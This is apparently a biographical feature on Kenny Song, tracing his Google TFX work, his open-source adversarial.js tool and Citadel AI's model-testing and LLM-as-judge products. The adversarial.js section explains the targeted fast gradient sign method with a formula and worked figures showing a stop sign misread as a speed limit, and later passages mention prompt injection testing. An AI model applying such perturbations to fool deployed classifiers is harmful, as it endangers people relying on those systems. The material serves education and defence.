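# Kenny Song: from machine learning at Google to co-founding Citadel AI

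## Education and work at Google, 2013 to 2020

Kenny Song is an American product manager and software developer. He co-founded Citadel AI, a Tokyo company that sells software for testing and monitoring AI systems, and is its chief technology officer. Before that he worked at Google, where he spent part of his time on the internal software that keeps machine learning models running. A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from example data.

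### NYU Shanghai

Song went to school in New Jersey and began attending college hackathons while in high school. In 2013 he joined the first class of NYU Shanghai, New York University's campus in China, and he graduated in 2017 with majors in mathematics and computer science. In a later interview for NYU Shanghai's *Alumni Voices*, he said he chose the university because it was new. He wanted something high-risk and high-reward, and he saw building a university community from scratch as a sort of start-up.

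His fellow students elected him the first president of their student government, which spent part of its first year writing a constitution. In his second year he founded and directed HackShanghai. Over 24 hours on 15 and 16 November 2014, teams of up to four students built software for prizes worth ¥100,000, according to the event's site, HackShanghai (2014). About 250 students took part. Weeks beforehand, Song told MLH (2014), an organisation that supports student hackathons, that he had looked for a college hackathon after arriving in Shanghai and found none. Because such events were unfamiliar, Chinese students hesitated to travel to one and companies hesitated to pay for an experiment. The student organisers worked on it for six months, and sponsors included the bank ICBC and Goldman Sachs. Song believed it was the first college hackathon in China and later described it as the largest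 hackathon the country had yet seen, though both claims come only from the organisers.

He spent three semesters at NYU's campus in Abu Dhabi, where he and four other students built RoadWatch, an app meant to reduce road accidents. It used a driver's phone to track speeding, tailgating and swerving and calculate a safety score, and a smartwatch to monitor heart rate and hand movement for signs of drowsiness. Police had a separate web map, where they could draw a zone around an accident or a sandstorm and send drivers in it an audio alert or a new speed limit, as NYU Shanghai's *RoadWatch to the Rescue* (2016) describes. In February 2016 the app won the university category of a competition run by the government of the United Arab Emirates, earning the team 1 million dirhams, a little over $272,000. NYU Abu Dhabi's *RoadWatch App wins UAE Best m-government Service Award* (2016) reports 94 entries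 from 21 universities. A public vote chose the winner from four finalists. Neither university's account separates Song's work from that of his teammates.

### From internships to Google Brain

Song first worked at Google as a software intern in New York. In his third year at university, he spent three months in California as an associate product manager intern at X, the company's research lab. He worked on Project Loon, an attempt to bring internet access to remote areas from high-altitude balloons. NYU Shanghai's graduation profile, *Kenny Song*, lists both internships in that order, followed by his full-time job as an associate product manager, a junior product management role. Soon after graduating, he told NYU that he was helping to launch several Google Shopping products and hoped to transfer to Google's Tokyo office the next year.

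By October 2018 he had moved to Google Brain, Google's deep learning research team. He spoke at an AI conference in London that month, and the organiser's speaker biography, O'Reilly's *Kenny Song* (2018), lists him as a product manager on the team. His product was TensorFlow Extended (TFX), Google's platform for managing a model's whole lifecycle, from checking data to training, evaluating and deploying the model. TFX builds on TensorFlow, Google's open-source library for building and training machine learning models.

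The same biography lists earlier "software engineering and product management roles" at Jigsaw, Project Loon and Google Shopping. The university's accounts do not mention Jigsaw, a company owned by Google's parent Alphabet. His posts at Loon and Shopping were both in product management, so the software engineering role was at Jigsaw. It was probably the New York internship, the only software post on record before 2018. NYU Shanghai names the internship's employer as Google, but people often use that name loosely for Alphabet's other companies.

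Song's two accounts of his time at Google are hard to reconcile because, taken literally, they describe different jobs during the same three years. On the podcast Practical AI in 2025, he said he worked at Google Brain from 2017 to 2020. In the NYU Shanghai interview, he said he spent about three years at Google in California as a product manager on the search team, improving results for shopping queries, and did not mention Google Brain.

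Statements from the time settle most of this. He worked on Shopping after graduating in mid-2017 and had moved to TFX by October 2018, so he switched within about his first sixteen months. He moved to Tokyo in March 2020. If he stayed at Google Brain until he left the company, he was there for roughly a year and a half or more. "2017 to 2020" fits his time at Google as a whole. The NYU interview seems to have included his earlier work and left out the later work, perhaps because Search is easier to explain to prospective students than a machine learning platform.

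### Product manager or engineer

Sources disagree more about what he did there. In UTokyo IPC's *株式会社Citadel AI*, an investor in his company introduces him as an engineer who led the TensorFlow development team at Google. His co-founder, Rick Kobayashi, called him a core member of the TensorFlow team on the podcast. The University of Tokyo's *Building a citadel of reliable AI for the real world* (2022) calls him an "artificial intelligence engineer" near the top and a "product manager" further down.

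Song calls himself a product manager. Citadel AI's job advertisement, *Founding Software Engineer* (2022), describes him as a former Google Brain product manager who was responsible for developing TensorFlow, TFX and AutoML, a family of tools that automate parts of building a model. A product manager decides what a product should do, whom it is for, and in what order to build it. Engineers design the system and write the code. The manager usually has no authority over them and has to understand the technology well enough to judge what is feasible, which is how Song described the job in his first months at Google. "Responsible for developing" is therefore a fair description of his role, but it is misleading to readers who don't know what product managers do. The word "manager" may also explain why an investor thought he led a team of engineers.

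The dates rule out the strongest version of the claim. Google released TensorFlow to the public in 2015, when Song was an undergraduate, and launched TFX internally in 2017. *TFX* (Baylor, Breck and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the platform to outsiders, appeared that August, within months of his graduation. He is not among its 22 authors. *Towards ML Engineering* (Katsiapis, Karmarkar and colleagues, 2020), a later history of the platform, does not list him as an author either, but it includes him among more than a hundred past and outside collaborators thanked for having "materially influenced" the work. Denis Baylor, the first author of the 2017 paper, is also on that list, so being on it does not imply a minor role. The list is alphabetical and does not describe what anyone contributed.

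The evidence supports a narrower role than the investor describes, though still a substantial one. Song was a product manager for TFX, trusted enough to present it at a conference with a colleague, Quentin de Laroussilhe, and he was probably still in that job when Google released a public version in early 2019. No account records which features or decisions were his. UTokyo IPC also presents Citadel AI's products as a distillation of the technical knowledge its CTO gained at Google, but as a product manager he would have learned mainly what teams need from such a platform and where their models fail.

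### How TFX checks a model

Google needed such a platform because training is only a small part of putting a model into production, where it serves real users. Before TFX, teams at Google often connected the other parts with their own scripts, which broke easily and duplicated one another. Baylor and colleagues reported that a shared platform cut the time to production from months to weeks.

Suppose a delivery company wants to use one field in the order record, the distance in kilometres, to predict how many minutes an order will take.

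1. *Analysing the data.* TFX reads the past orders and computes statistics for each field: how many records contain it and, for a number, the mean, the spread and the shape of the distribution.
2. *Validating the data.* It compares the records with a schema, a written description of what the data should look like. Here the schema might require every order to have a distance, as a number between 0 and 50. TFX can draft the schema from a sample, and the team then maintains it. When a record breaks a rule, the software flags the anomaly with a plain explanation and a suggested remedy. Sometimes the remedy is to change the schema, because the world has changed and the new value is legitimate.
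3. *Training.* TensorFlow fits the model to the data. Suppose it arrives at a simple rule: 10 minutes, plus 3 for every kilometre. TFX packages any conversions applied to the data together with the model, so that live orders go through the same ones.
4. *Evaluating.* The team tests the model on orders it has not seen, both overall and on slices of the data, such as a single city, where a good average can hide poor results. An automatic check then confirms that the model loads and runs without crashing, and compares its accuracy with a fixed threshold and with the model already in use. If it fails, TFX does not release it and alerts the team.
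5. *Deploying.* A separate program, TensorFlow Serving, loads the approved model and answers live requests.
6. *Monitoring.* The platform computes the same statistics on live data and compares them with those from training. Fresh orders also go back to the first step, and a new version of the model comes out at the end.

Suppose that, some months after release, a programmer updates the ordering app and the distance field switches from kilometres to miles. For an order from 10 kilometres away, the model now receives 6.2 instead of 10 and predicts a little under 29 minutes instead of 40. The delivery still takes 40 minutes. Every forecast is too short, and the error grows with distance, reaching nearly 23 minutes at 20 kilometres.

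The record passes every rule in the schema because the field is present and holds a number between 0 and 50. Nothing crashes, and the model returns a plausible answer. An ordinary program often stops with an error when its input is wrong, but a model will produce a prediction from almost any number.

This is a case of data drift, a change over time in the data a model receives, which can make the model less accurate than it was in testing. Drift can also happen without a programming mistake. If customers farther away began to order, the distances would shift too, and the model might or might not stay accurate.

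Whether the checks catch the fault depends on its size. Had the app switched to metres, the field would have read 10,000 and the range rule would have caught it. A switch to miles would show up in the statistics, as a fall in the average distance from 8 to about 5. TFX also lets a team set limits on a field's distribution, but Baylor and colleagues warned that these are hard to tune because some movement in the data is normal. Limits that are too tight produce so many alerts that people switch them off, while limits that are too loose would miss the change to miles. Most of the bugs Baylor and colleagues had seen were dramatic enough for loose limits to catch, though they added that they might not have noticed subtler ones.

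Comparing predictions with actual delivery times would also expose the problem within a day. Many models don't get feedback that quickly. A bank, for example, may wait years to learn whether a borrower it approved will default. Automatic retraining would not necessarily fix the problem either, because as long as the training data mixed kilometres with miles, each new version would learn a compromise that suited neither unit.

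Faults of this sort occur even in well-run systems, including Google's. When the Google Play app store moved its recommendations to TFX, engineers compared one day's live data with the training data and found several fields that were always present in training but always missing from the live logs. The model had still been returning recommendations, but a controlled experiment showed that removing the mismatch raised app installs from the store's main page by 2%.

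### Who could afford the checks

Song became acutely aware of data drift at Google Brain, according to the University of Tokyo feature. The platform he worked on there had thousands of users within Alphabet by 2020, and its pipelines produced tens of thousands of models a day, according to Katsiapis and colleagues. Breck, Zinkevich and colleagues (2019) reported in *Data Validation for Machine Learning* that hundreds of product teams used the platform's data checks.

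When Baylor and colleagues first offered product teams the automatic check on new models, none had asked for it and few switched it on. It took computing power and effort to set up, and did not make models more accurate. Teams changed their minds after a failure in production that the check would have prevented. For anyone thinking of selling such checks, the need was real, but customers might not feel it until something had gone wrong.

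Companies could still have reason to pay for machine learning infrastructure, although Google had been giving TFX away since 2019. In 2020, the public version still lacked parts of the internal system, including the continuous pipelines that Google ran. More importantly, companies needed people to install the free software, connect it to their data and keep it working. Katsiapis and colleagues named more than 150 current members of the TFX team, some of them in management or advocacy. On Practical AI, Song said that Google could afford "hundreds of platform engineers" to build this kind of infrastructure for its own use, but most other organisations could not.

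## Research in Tokyo and the founding of Citadel AI

### A year at the University of Tokyo

Song had planned to start something of his own since he learned to program in high school. He moved to Tokyo in March 2020, and a scholarship from Japan's education ministry supported him for about a year at the University of Tokyo's Graduate School of Information Science and Technology. He told NYU Shanghai that he went partly for time to decide what problem to work on and partly to meet potential co-founders. He chose to research the security of machine learning systems.

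Accounts of his status there differ. The University of Tokyo feature says he joined the school as a researcher, while TechTalks' *Create adversarial examples with this interactive JavaScript tool*, which The Next Web (2020) reprinted on 27 November, describes him as a graduate student. Both labels may refer to the same position. The university takes in international research students, who work in a graduate school for a set term and receive no degree, according to its *Undergraduate Research Students* page. Its *Prospective Students* page explains that the ministry's scholarship has a "research student" category that covers them as well as people studying for master's degrees and doctorates. Song was probably a non-degree research student, since he stayed only about a year and has not mentioned a Tokyo degree, but no account confirms this.

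### Rick Kobayashi and the founding

Song's co-founder, Hironori "Rick" Kobayashi, graduated from the University of Tokyo in electronic engineering in 1986. He joined Mitsubishi Corporation, a large Japanese trading house, and spent much of his career running businesses connected with it. His speaker biography for InsureTech Connect Asia, an insurance technology conference, lists him as president of Loyalty Marketing, the company behind the Ponta shopping-points scheme, and as a senior vice president of Mitsubishi's American arm. He then became chief executive of Indiana Packers, an American meat processor. While in America he also worked on Mitsubishi's investments in information technology start-ups, which led him to consider founding an AI company.

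The two men met online while Kobayashi was still in Indiana. The University of Tokyo feature describes Song as working for Google Brain at the time, so they would have met before Song enrolled in graduate school, which he did partly to look for a co-founder. No account explains how they found each other. Kobayashi returned to Japan in June 2020, and they met in person in the months that followed.

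In October they entered FoundX, a University of Tokyo programme for start-ups. According to Univ Journal, it selects from the university's students and graduates, so Kobayashi was eligible as a graduate. FoundX gave them a free room for a year. The start-ups reported their progress to each other twice a week, and Kobayashi recalled that hearing about the others' progress put useful pressure on them.

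They incorporated Citadel AI on 10 December 2020, the founding date given by both UTokyo IPC and *Citadel AI Inc*, a profile by Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO. The partnership was already public by 18 November, when Song published an article with the byline "Co-founder of Citadel AI". He later told NYU Shanghai that he did about a year of graduate school, left, and then started a company. But a year from March 2020 would have ended in spring 2021, so he was probably still at the university when the company began.

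Kobayashi became chief executive and led business development, while Song became chief technology officer. By September 2022 Song was building the products with three other engineers. Kobayashi said on Practical AI that the idea of selling such tools to companies with few AI engineers was Song's. The company was named after a fortress because it was meant to protect people from the risks of AI.

### How adversarial.js works

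In November 2020, while the company was taking shape, Song released adversarial.js, a free, open-source library for making adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. He wrote it with TensorFlow.js, the JavaScript version of the software he had worked on at Google, and put a demonstration on a web page. The model runs in the visitor's browser, so there is nothing to install.

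A visitor first chooses a model and a sample image, then runs the model on the image to see its normal prediction. Next, the visitor picks an attack technique and a target label, which is the wrong answer the attack should produce, and clicks "Generate". In Song's example, the image shows a stop sign and the target label is a 120 km/h speed limit. The altered image still looks like a stop sign to a person, but the model classifies it as a 120 km/h sign with 99.9% confidence.

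The tool uses the model's own gradients to find the alteration. The model receives an image as a list of brightness values. The loss is a number that falls as the model's confidence in the target label rises. The gradient shows, for each brightness value, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. Training uses gradients to change the model, whereas the attack keeps the model fixed and changes the image.

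*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced one of the simplest techniques, the fast gradient sign method. In the version that aims for a chosen label, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) gives it, the new image is

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t))

where x is the original image, t is the target label and ε is the amount by which each brightness value moves. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope and throws away its size.

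If three brightness values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are 120, 200 and 45, with gradients of +0.0003, −0.0001 and +0.0002, and ε is 4, the method moves each value against its gradient, to 116, 204 and 41. Nobody would notice these changes, and they lower the loss by only 0.0024. But a small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 such values. If the gradients average 0.0002 in size, moving every value by 4 lowers the loss by nearly 10. When the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the model's confidence in the target label, a common choice, that fall raises the confidence from 0.005% to about 93%.

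The arithmetic is accurate only if the slopes stay the same while the image changes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that neural networks behave enough like this for the trick to work. One network in its experiments misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But the slopes do change, so one big step can fail. A later refinement works better by taking many small steps and recalculating the gradient after each.

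TechTalks found that many attacks in Song's demonstration did not work consistently, and that some only lowered the model's confidence in the correct label without switching it to the attacker's chosen one. Depending on the technique, the changes can also be visible. The 99.9% stop sign result is therefore better than typical. That attack also alters a digital file, so someone who wanted to fool a car would have to tamper with the image after the camera had taken it, or alter the sign itself in a way that still worked from different distances and in different light.

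### Song's case for machine learning security

Song told TechTalks that machine learning was at a stage like the early internet, when people built exciting applications and assumed that everyone else meant well. Developers had designed their models, he said, for a "best-case, I.I.D., non-adversarial world". I.I.D. stands for "independent and identically distributed", which in practice means that the data a model receives in use come from the same source and follow the same patterns as its training data. An attacker breaks that assumption by seeking out inputs that the model handles badly.

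His article *Breaking Your Neural Network with Adversarial Examples* appeared on the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's website on 18 November 2020. He warned that adversarial examples could let people impersonate others in facial recognition systems or get malware past antivirus software. Researchers had published thousands of papers on the problem, but few practitioners spent anything on defending against it. He attributed this partly to low visibility, since most of the knowledge was confined to research literature. His remedy was a web page that anyone could play with.

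One defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which developers add such examples to the training data so that the model learns to handle them. Song wrote that no defence was universal and that many had proved ineffective. Research from the time supports this. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and got around seven of them.

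The article advised readers to work with an expert on their defences and invited them to contact its author, by then a co-founder of Citadel AI. He also told TechTalks that "next-gen cybersecurity companies" had an important role in defining best practice. TechTalks called him an independent researcher and did not mention that he was founding a company. Adversarial.js probably served as early marketing as well as public education, though this does not make the research less sound.

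### From attacks to everyday failures

On Practical AI, Song said that Citadel AI at first focused heavily on adversarial attacks because they were a hot research topic, but found after a few months that companies were not interested. It then turned to testing and monitoring predictive models, which output a label, a number or a probability. Earlier in the same conversation, he had said that the company started out with monitoring. His later, more detailed account fits the evidence from 2020 better, since his article and his remarks to TechTalks that November were all about attackers. The company must have changed direction quickly, because by May 2021 it had a trial version of Citadel Radar, its monitoring product, according to The Bridge's *Japan's Citadel AI secures seed round to automatically detect errors in predictions*.

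Before Song reached Tokyo, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) had already reported on interviews with 28 organisations, conducted for Microsoft. All of them said the security of their AI systems mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose adversarial examples in the physical world, such as a doctored road sign. One security analyst said attacks on models looked "futuristic" and that the company worried mainly about targeted phishing emails and malware.

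The number of organisations willing to assign staff was a better guide to who might pay than the number that wanted guidance, which required no commitment. A hopeful founder could still have read the same interviews as a sign of demand, because 22 of the 25 organisations that gave a clear answer said they lacked the right tools and wanted guidance. Most of the organisations were in security-sensitive fields such as banking and health care, so ordinary companies were probably less interested than those interviewed. The study provides little direct evidence about Japan, as most of those interviewed were in the United States or Europe.

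Song attributed this to visibility, which explains part of it. Only five of the 28 organisations told Siva Kumar and colleagues that they had a working knowledge of the subject. But some researchers also doubted that companies faced the threat as the field usually studied it. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly considered "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Four of the five researchers worked at Google, and one of them, Ian Goodfellow, had helped to start this line of research. In July 2020, *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* still described it as unclear how the standard picture of an attacker applied to image models in use.

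Song's demonstration shows why the doubt was reasonable. Its attacks can calculate gradients because the whole model is in the visitor's browser. Companies normally keep their models on their own servers, where outsiders cannot inspect them. Some attacks work without gradients, but a criminal may find phishing easier. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concluded that security incidents involving machine learning were less common than ordinary ones. This had not changed much by 2026 in at least one field, network intrusion detection, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever having used gradients to evade detection.

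The people who build models may also be the wrong customers for protection against adversarial attacks. In *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 people and found that professionals with a cybersecurity background were more likely to worry about these attacks, while a machine learning background made no clear difference. With so few respondents, this is a hint at most.

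Researchers may study an attack simply because it is possible, and find the problem more attractive if there is no good defence, but a customer needs to know how likely the attack is, what it would cost, and whether the product would stop it. Citadel AI would have been asking companies to pay for protection against an attack few had seen, even though its own chief technology officer had written that no defence was universal.

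Testing and monitoring were easier to justify because a model can fail without an attacker. Data drift, which Song had encountered at Google, also breaks the I.I.D. assumption. He later told the University of Tokyo that his research into "security risks — reliability risks" of AI had led the founders to the opportunity in testing and monitoring. The two kinds of risk overlap, but a company can see that it has a reliability problem when its sales forecasts start to go wrong.

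The change of direction caused some confusion. Global University Venturing's *Daily deal net October 4 2021* (2021) still described Citadel AI as a developer of cybersecurity technology. UTokyo IPC's profile leaves out the adversarial period and says the founders set out to address growing concern in the West about whether AI was reliable. Its example is the European Union's draft AI law of April 2021, which came four months after they incorporated the company.

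By then Kobayashi was describing how models could fail without an attacker. He told The Bridge that a model sees only clean data during development but encounters all sorts of data in use, including typing mistakes. People tend to assume that a computer's answer is right, and find it hard to point out when it is wrong. Contractors who built AI systems for other companies typically did not offer automated maintenance after installing them, so customers had to notice for themselves when the predictions went bad.

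## Technical work as CTO: from prediction models to language models

### Song's role

Citadel AI advertised for founding engineers to work "side-by-side with our CTO (Kenny)", which suggests that Song worked hands-on in a small team. Past projects included a server that calculated data drift, a dashboard for diagnosing problems, and an engine that generated adversarial examples for tables of data, so the company had built some of the early attack research into its software. The team also used TFX, the platform Song had managed at Google.

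In 2022 Song told the University of Tokyo that the technical goal was to handle more kinds of applications and data. Founding engineers also had a say in the direction, since the job advertisement promised them a part in defining the products. Song also speaks for the company on technical matters, though in Japan colleagues have given several of its technical talks. On Practical AI, Kobayashi deferred to him on why a tested model still needs monitoring.

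Song introduced himself as co-founder and CTO on that podcast in 2025. Kobayashi mentioned that GPT-5 was out, so the recording dates from August 2025 or soon after. Citadel AI's *AI Research Engineer* (2026), a job advertisement from March of that year, does not name a CTO. Song probably still has the job, but the latest dated confirmation is more than a year old.

### Radar and Lens

Song divided work on a predictive model into three stages: building it, evaluating it, and monitoring it in use. He told the University of Tokyo that open-source software had made building models fairly easy, but that evaluating and monitoring them remained hard. Citadel AI built one product for evaluation and another for monitoring.

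Citadel Radar, the monitoring product, came first. The usual way to check a live model's accuracy is to have people label a sample of its inputs and compare their labels with its predictions. Citadel AI argued in *第7回 AI原則の実践の在り方に関する検討会【公表資料】* (2023), its slides for a Japanese government panel on AI principles, that this is too slow to warn of problems in time. Radar checks inputs and outputs for drift, outliers and invalid values as they arrive, without waiting for labels, and can block suspicious cases.

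Radar is fast because it does not wait for labels, but without them it can only detect that data or predictions look unusual. It cannot measure how many predictions are wrong. Suppose roadworks add ten minutes to every trip made by the delivery company described earlier. The distances and forecasts would still look normal, but every forecast would be ten minutes short, and only the actual delivery times would reveal the error. Harmless drift can also set off an alert. This kind of monitoring is useful between human checks, but it does not replace them.

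Citadel Lens tests a model before release. It adds noise to the inputs to see whether the model still answers correctly, searches for areas where the model has learned too little, and estimates which labels in the data are wrong. A common way to find wrong labels is to look for examples where a model confidently predicts a different label, then ask a person to check them. For fairness, Lens compares error rates between groups, such as men and women, and between combinations of groups, such as women of a particular race. According to Citadel AI's case study for the British government, Lens works with any type of model.

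The search for weak areas matters because a high overall accuracy can hide them. Suppose a manufacturer uses 1,000 photographs to test a model that spots defective parts. The model gets 882 of 900 right (98%) in normal light, but only 55 of 100 (55%) in dim light. Its overall accuracy is 93.7%, but the dim photographs are a tenth of the test and produce 45 of the 63 errors. If the manufacturer then installs the model in a poorly lit factory, it will be wrong almost half the time. Citadel AI (2024) used the same overall figure in a slide about a model whose accuracy ranged from 100% in some areas of its data to 42% in others.

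Finding such a group is harder when nobody has recorded which photographs are dim. Software can search for clusters of errors, but when it searches many small groups, some will look weak by chance. If a model is 93.7% accurate everywhere and someone divides the test examples into groups of ten, about 2% of the groups will have three or more errors. A suspected weak spot therefore needs testing on new examples.

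A search also cannot find a weakness that the test data do not cover. If the manufacturer had supplied only well-lit photographs, Lens would have had no dim ones to test. Citadel AI acknowledges in its profile at the Coalition for Health AI, an American healthcare group, that results depend on how good and representative the customer's data are.

### The move to language models

Large language models (LLMs) are trained on large amounts of text and generate text in reply to a prompt. In May 2023 neither Lens nor Radar could test them, and Citadel AI told the British government that support was under development. Song later said that customers had started asking about LLMs around that time. They typically had a prototype chatbot and wanted to make it safe enough to release. They worried about toxic replies, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and prompt injection,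 in which a user writes text designed to override the developer's instructions.

The first result was LangCheck, an open-source Python library of measures for evaluating text, which the company released in October 2023. Song said there were few standard measures at the time, particularly outside English, and that his customers had text in Japanese, Chinese and German. Takehito Matsuba, the company's chief operating officer, listed some of LangCheck's measures in a talk on quality management, *生成 AI の品質マネジメント* (2024). Some, such as toxicity, fluency and a reading-ease score for Japanese, need only the text. Others compare an answer with a reference answer or check whether it agrees with a source document. In April 2024 the company released a commercial version, Lens for LLMs, with an interface and analysis tools.

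Kobayashi said that by the time of the podcast, the company was merging Radar's features into Lens. Citadel AI's *AIセーフティ強化に関する研究開発プロジェクト速報* (October 2025) presented Lens as a single platform, with tests during development and a firewall for live use.

Generated text needed new measures because the old ones, such as accuracy and recall, depend on a known right answer. Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are correct. Recall is the share of real cases that a model finds, such as the share of defective parts it flags. Both are easy to calculate when every photograph has a label, but a chatbot can answer the same question well or badly in many different ways.

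Earlier methods got around this by comparing the output with a reference answer. Kota Nakayama of Japan's National Institute of Informatics explained the limits in *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). One system may give the height of Mount Fuji in a full sentence and another may reply with just "3,776 m". BLEU, an older score, measures how many words an answer shares with the reference, while the newer BERTScore measures how similar the two texts are. Either can work for a question like this. But a request for conference talk ideas has no single reference answer, and two good ideas may share hardly any words.

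### Calibrating a judge

Song said that most of his customers, and most of the industry, had settled on using an LLM as a judge. The developer instructs a language model to assess another system's output against a stated criterion. The criterion can be general, such as whether an answer is relevant to the question, or specific to one business. Song gave the example of checking whether a refund chatbot's answers follow the company's refund policy.

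Specific measures matter because general ones do not transfer well. Citadel AI interviewed 28 companies for a project commissioned by NEDO, a Japanese government research and development agency, and found that each use called for different criteria. It concluded that a general-purpose measure would be hard to build. The company benefits from this conclusion because it sells software for writing custom measures, but the conclusion is plausible. In the refund example, a general test of fluency would miss the error in a polite, well-written answer that promised the wrong refund.

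For the refund chatbot, the procedure Song described would work like this:

1. *Choose the criteria.* The team decides what counts as a failure, such as promising money the policy does not allow.
2. *Label a sample.* People read 50 to 100 answers and mark each one as a pass or a fail.
3. *Write the judge prompt.* The team puts the criteria into written instructions for a language model, which marks the same answers.
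4. *Compare and revise.* The team measures how closely the model's marks match the human ones and rewrites the instructions, usually several times, to bring them closer.
5. *Reuse the measure.* The judge can then score new versions of the chatbot in testing, monitor real conversations, or block bad answers before customers see them.

Evaluation needs human labels because human judgment is the standard, but it also has to be automated because people are slow and expensive. In *自動指標に基づく LLM アプリケーションの安全性評価* (2025), Citadel AI engineer Koki Ryu illustrated the scale with a hypothetical company whose 10,000 employees each use a chatbot five times a day. They would produce 50,000 exchanges a day, far too many for people to read.

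In Lens, the comparison in the fourth step appears as a table of agreements and disagreements, and users can open the answers on which the judge and the people differ. Suppose, for illustration, that people label 80 of the refund chatbot's answers and fail 20 of them:

| | Judge fails the answer | Judge passes the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People fail the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| People pass the answer | 2 | 58 | 60 |
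| Total | 14 | 66 | 80 |

The judge agrees with people on 70 of the 80 answers, or 87.5%, but a judge that passed every answer would still agree on 75%. The top row matters more to the company, since the judge misses 8 of the 20 failures there, or 40%. Accuracy and recall are useful again here because the human labels provide right answers to compare with, but these metrics now measure the judge instead of the chatbot.

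Twenty failures are too few to measure the miss rate precisely. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 22% to 61%, so this judge might miss fewer than a quarter of bad answers or more than half. To estimate the rate to within about ten percentage points, the team would need more than 90 failures. If one answer in four fails, that means labelling roughly 370 answers, several times the number Song suggested. The team could label fewer by collecting answers that are likely to be bad.

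Each revision of the prompt fits the judge more closely to those 80 answers, so the final score overstates how well the judge will do on new ones. A fair check requires a second set of labelled answers that nobody used while writing the prompt. Song did not mention this step on the podcast, though he was giving a short outline to a general audience.

The last step, reusing the measure, also needs more care than his outline suggests. Suppose the chatbot improves until only 2% of its answers are bad, and the company uses the same judge to filter 10,000 live answers. It catches 120 of the 200 bad ones. But it also wrongly fails one good answer in 30, as it did in the test, so it blocks about 327 of the 9,800 good ones. Nearly three-quarters of the answers it blocks are fine. A judge with this error rate might be acceptable for comparing two versions of a chatbot but still frustrate customers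 if the company uses it to filter what they see.

### Can a model judge a model?

Daniel Whitenack, one of the podcast's hosts, objected that using one model to evaluate another looks circular, and that someone then has to evaluate the evaluator. The worry is reasonable because two models that have learned from similar text may make the same mistakes. If both have learned that refund periods are usually 30 days, but the company allows 14, the evaluator may approve answers that give the wrong period.

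Song replied that human judgment is the "gold standard" and that the judge's task is to imitate it. Kobayashi likewise said that the system should follow the human. This does break the circle, because people who know the policy would fail the 30-day answers, and the comparison would show that they disagreed with the judge.

However, it works only for mistakes that appear in the sample. If an error affects one answer in 200, a random sample of 80 answers will contain no example of it about two times in three. The judge could then match every human label and still fail to detect that error in other answers.

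In *llm-jp-judge*, Nakayama, Kodama and colleagues presented a tool that uses LLMs to judge Japanese text, covering answer quality, longer conversations and safety. They also evaluated the judge's scores separately to see how far users could rely on them.

The human standard can change during evaluation. Ryu cited *Who Validates the Validators?*, a 2024 experiment by Shankar and colleagues in which people wrote criteria for judging LLM output. They kept adding criteria as they found new kinds of error, and they interpreted the existing criteria differently as they saw more examples. Ryu concluded that nobody can write a complete and accurate list before starting to evaluate. Early on, a reviewer might pass an answer that says "you should get your money back", then decide twenty answers later that it amounts to a promise. The reviewer would then need to correct the earlier labels before counting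 the judge's disagreements with them as errors.

His colleague Asei Sugiyama made a similar point in a chapter of AIQMI's *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), a collection of cases from a Japanese AI quality group. He wrote that the biggest challenge in using LLMs is setting clear criteria for natural language, and he treated evaluation as part of continuous improvement. The first step of Song's procedure is therefore best understood as a draft that the team revises along with the prompt.

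The judge can change as well. *When “Better” Prompts Hurt* (Commey, 2026) notes that the output of LLM applications varies from run to run and is sensitive to changes in the prompt or the model. A judge is itself an LLM application, so its calibration may no longer hold after the supplier updates the model. Whitenack asked about this too, but Song's answer covered only the initial calibration. The simplest remedy is to keep the labelled answers and repeat the comparison whenever the judge's model or prompt changes.

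In version 0.8.0 of LangCheck, Citadel AI added a way to calculate a confidence score when a judge chooses between two answers, according to the company's release notes. A team could use the score to have a person review low-confidence verdicts, though it would first have to check that those verdicts are wrong more often.

Song's reply therefore answers the objection that the method is circular, but it also means the method requires more labelling than "50 to 100" examples suggests. That number is enough to find an obviously bad judge and start improving it. A bank that wants to let a judge block answers automatically would need more labels, and would have to renew them as its policies, customers and models changed.

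### Before and after release

Song argued that generative AI, like predictive AI and ordinary software, needs testing before release and monitoring afterwards. A company first tests whether a chatbot meets its standard on chosen questions, for example that 80% or 90% of answers are good. After release, it applies the same measure to the questions customers ask.

Attacks make the need for both testing and filtering clearer. A company can test its chatbot against known prompt injections. NTT DATA's *Ensuring AI Safety* describes how the firm used Lens for LLMs to assess an in-house search system with one test set of attacks and another based on normal use. But Song said real attackers may try methods that nobody has tested, and he wanted a filter in place even for a model that resists 90% of attacks. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, someone who makes 20 attempts has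 an 88% chance of getting through at least once.

Kobayashi advised customers to begin with testing, even if they mainly wanted a live filter, because testing is when they align the measure with human judgment. An uncalibrated filter may block good answers or let bad ones through, and the company would have no way to tell how often.

Song thought some companies needed more control than others. He said start-ups face fairly low risk because they have no brand or existing business to protect, so they can release a prototype and improve it quickly. Large companies want thorough testing, monitoring and perhaps real-time filtering. This explains well who will pay for such software, and most of his customers are large. But it describes risk less well because it counts mainly what the company could lose, and dangerous advice from a start-up's medical chatbot can harm a patient as much as the same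 advice from a large company's.

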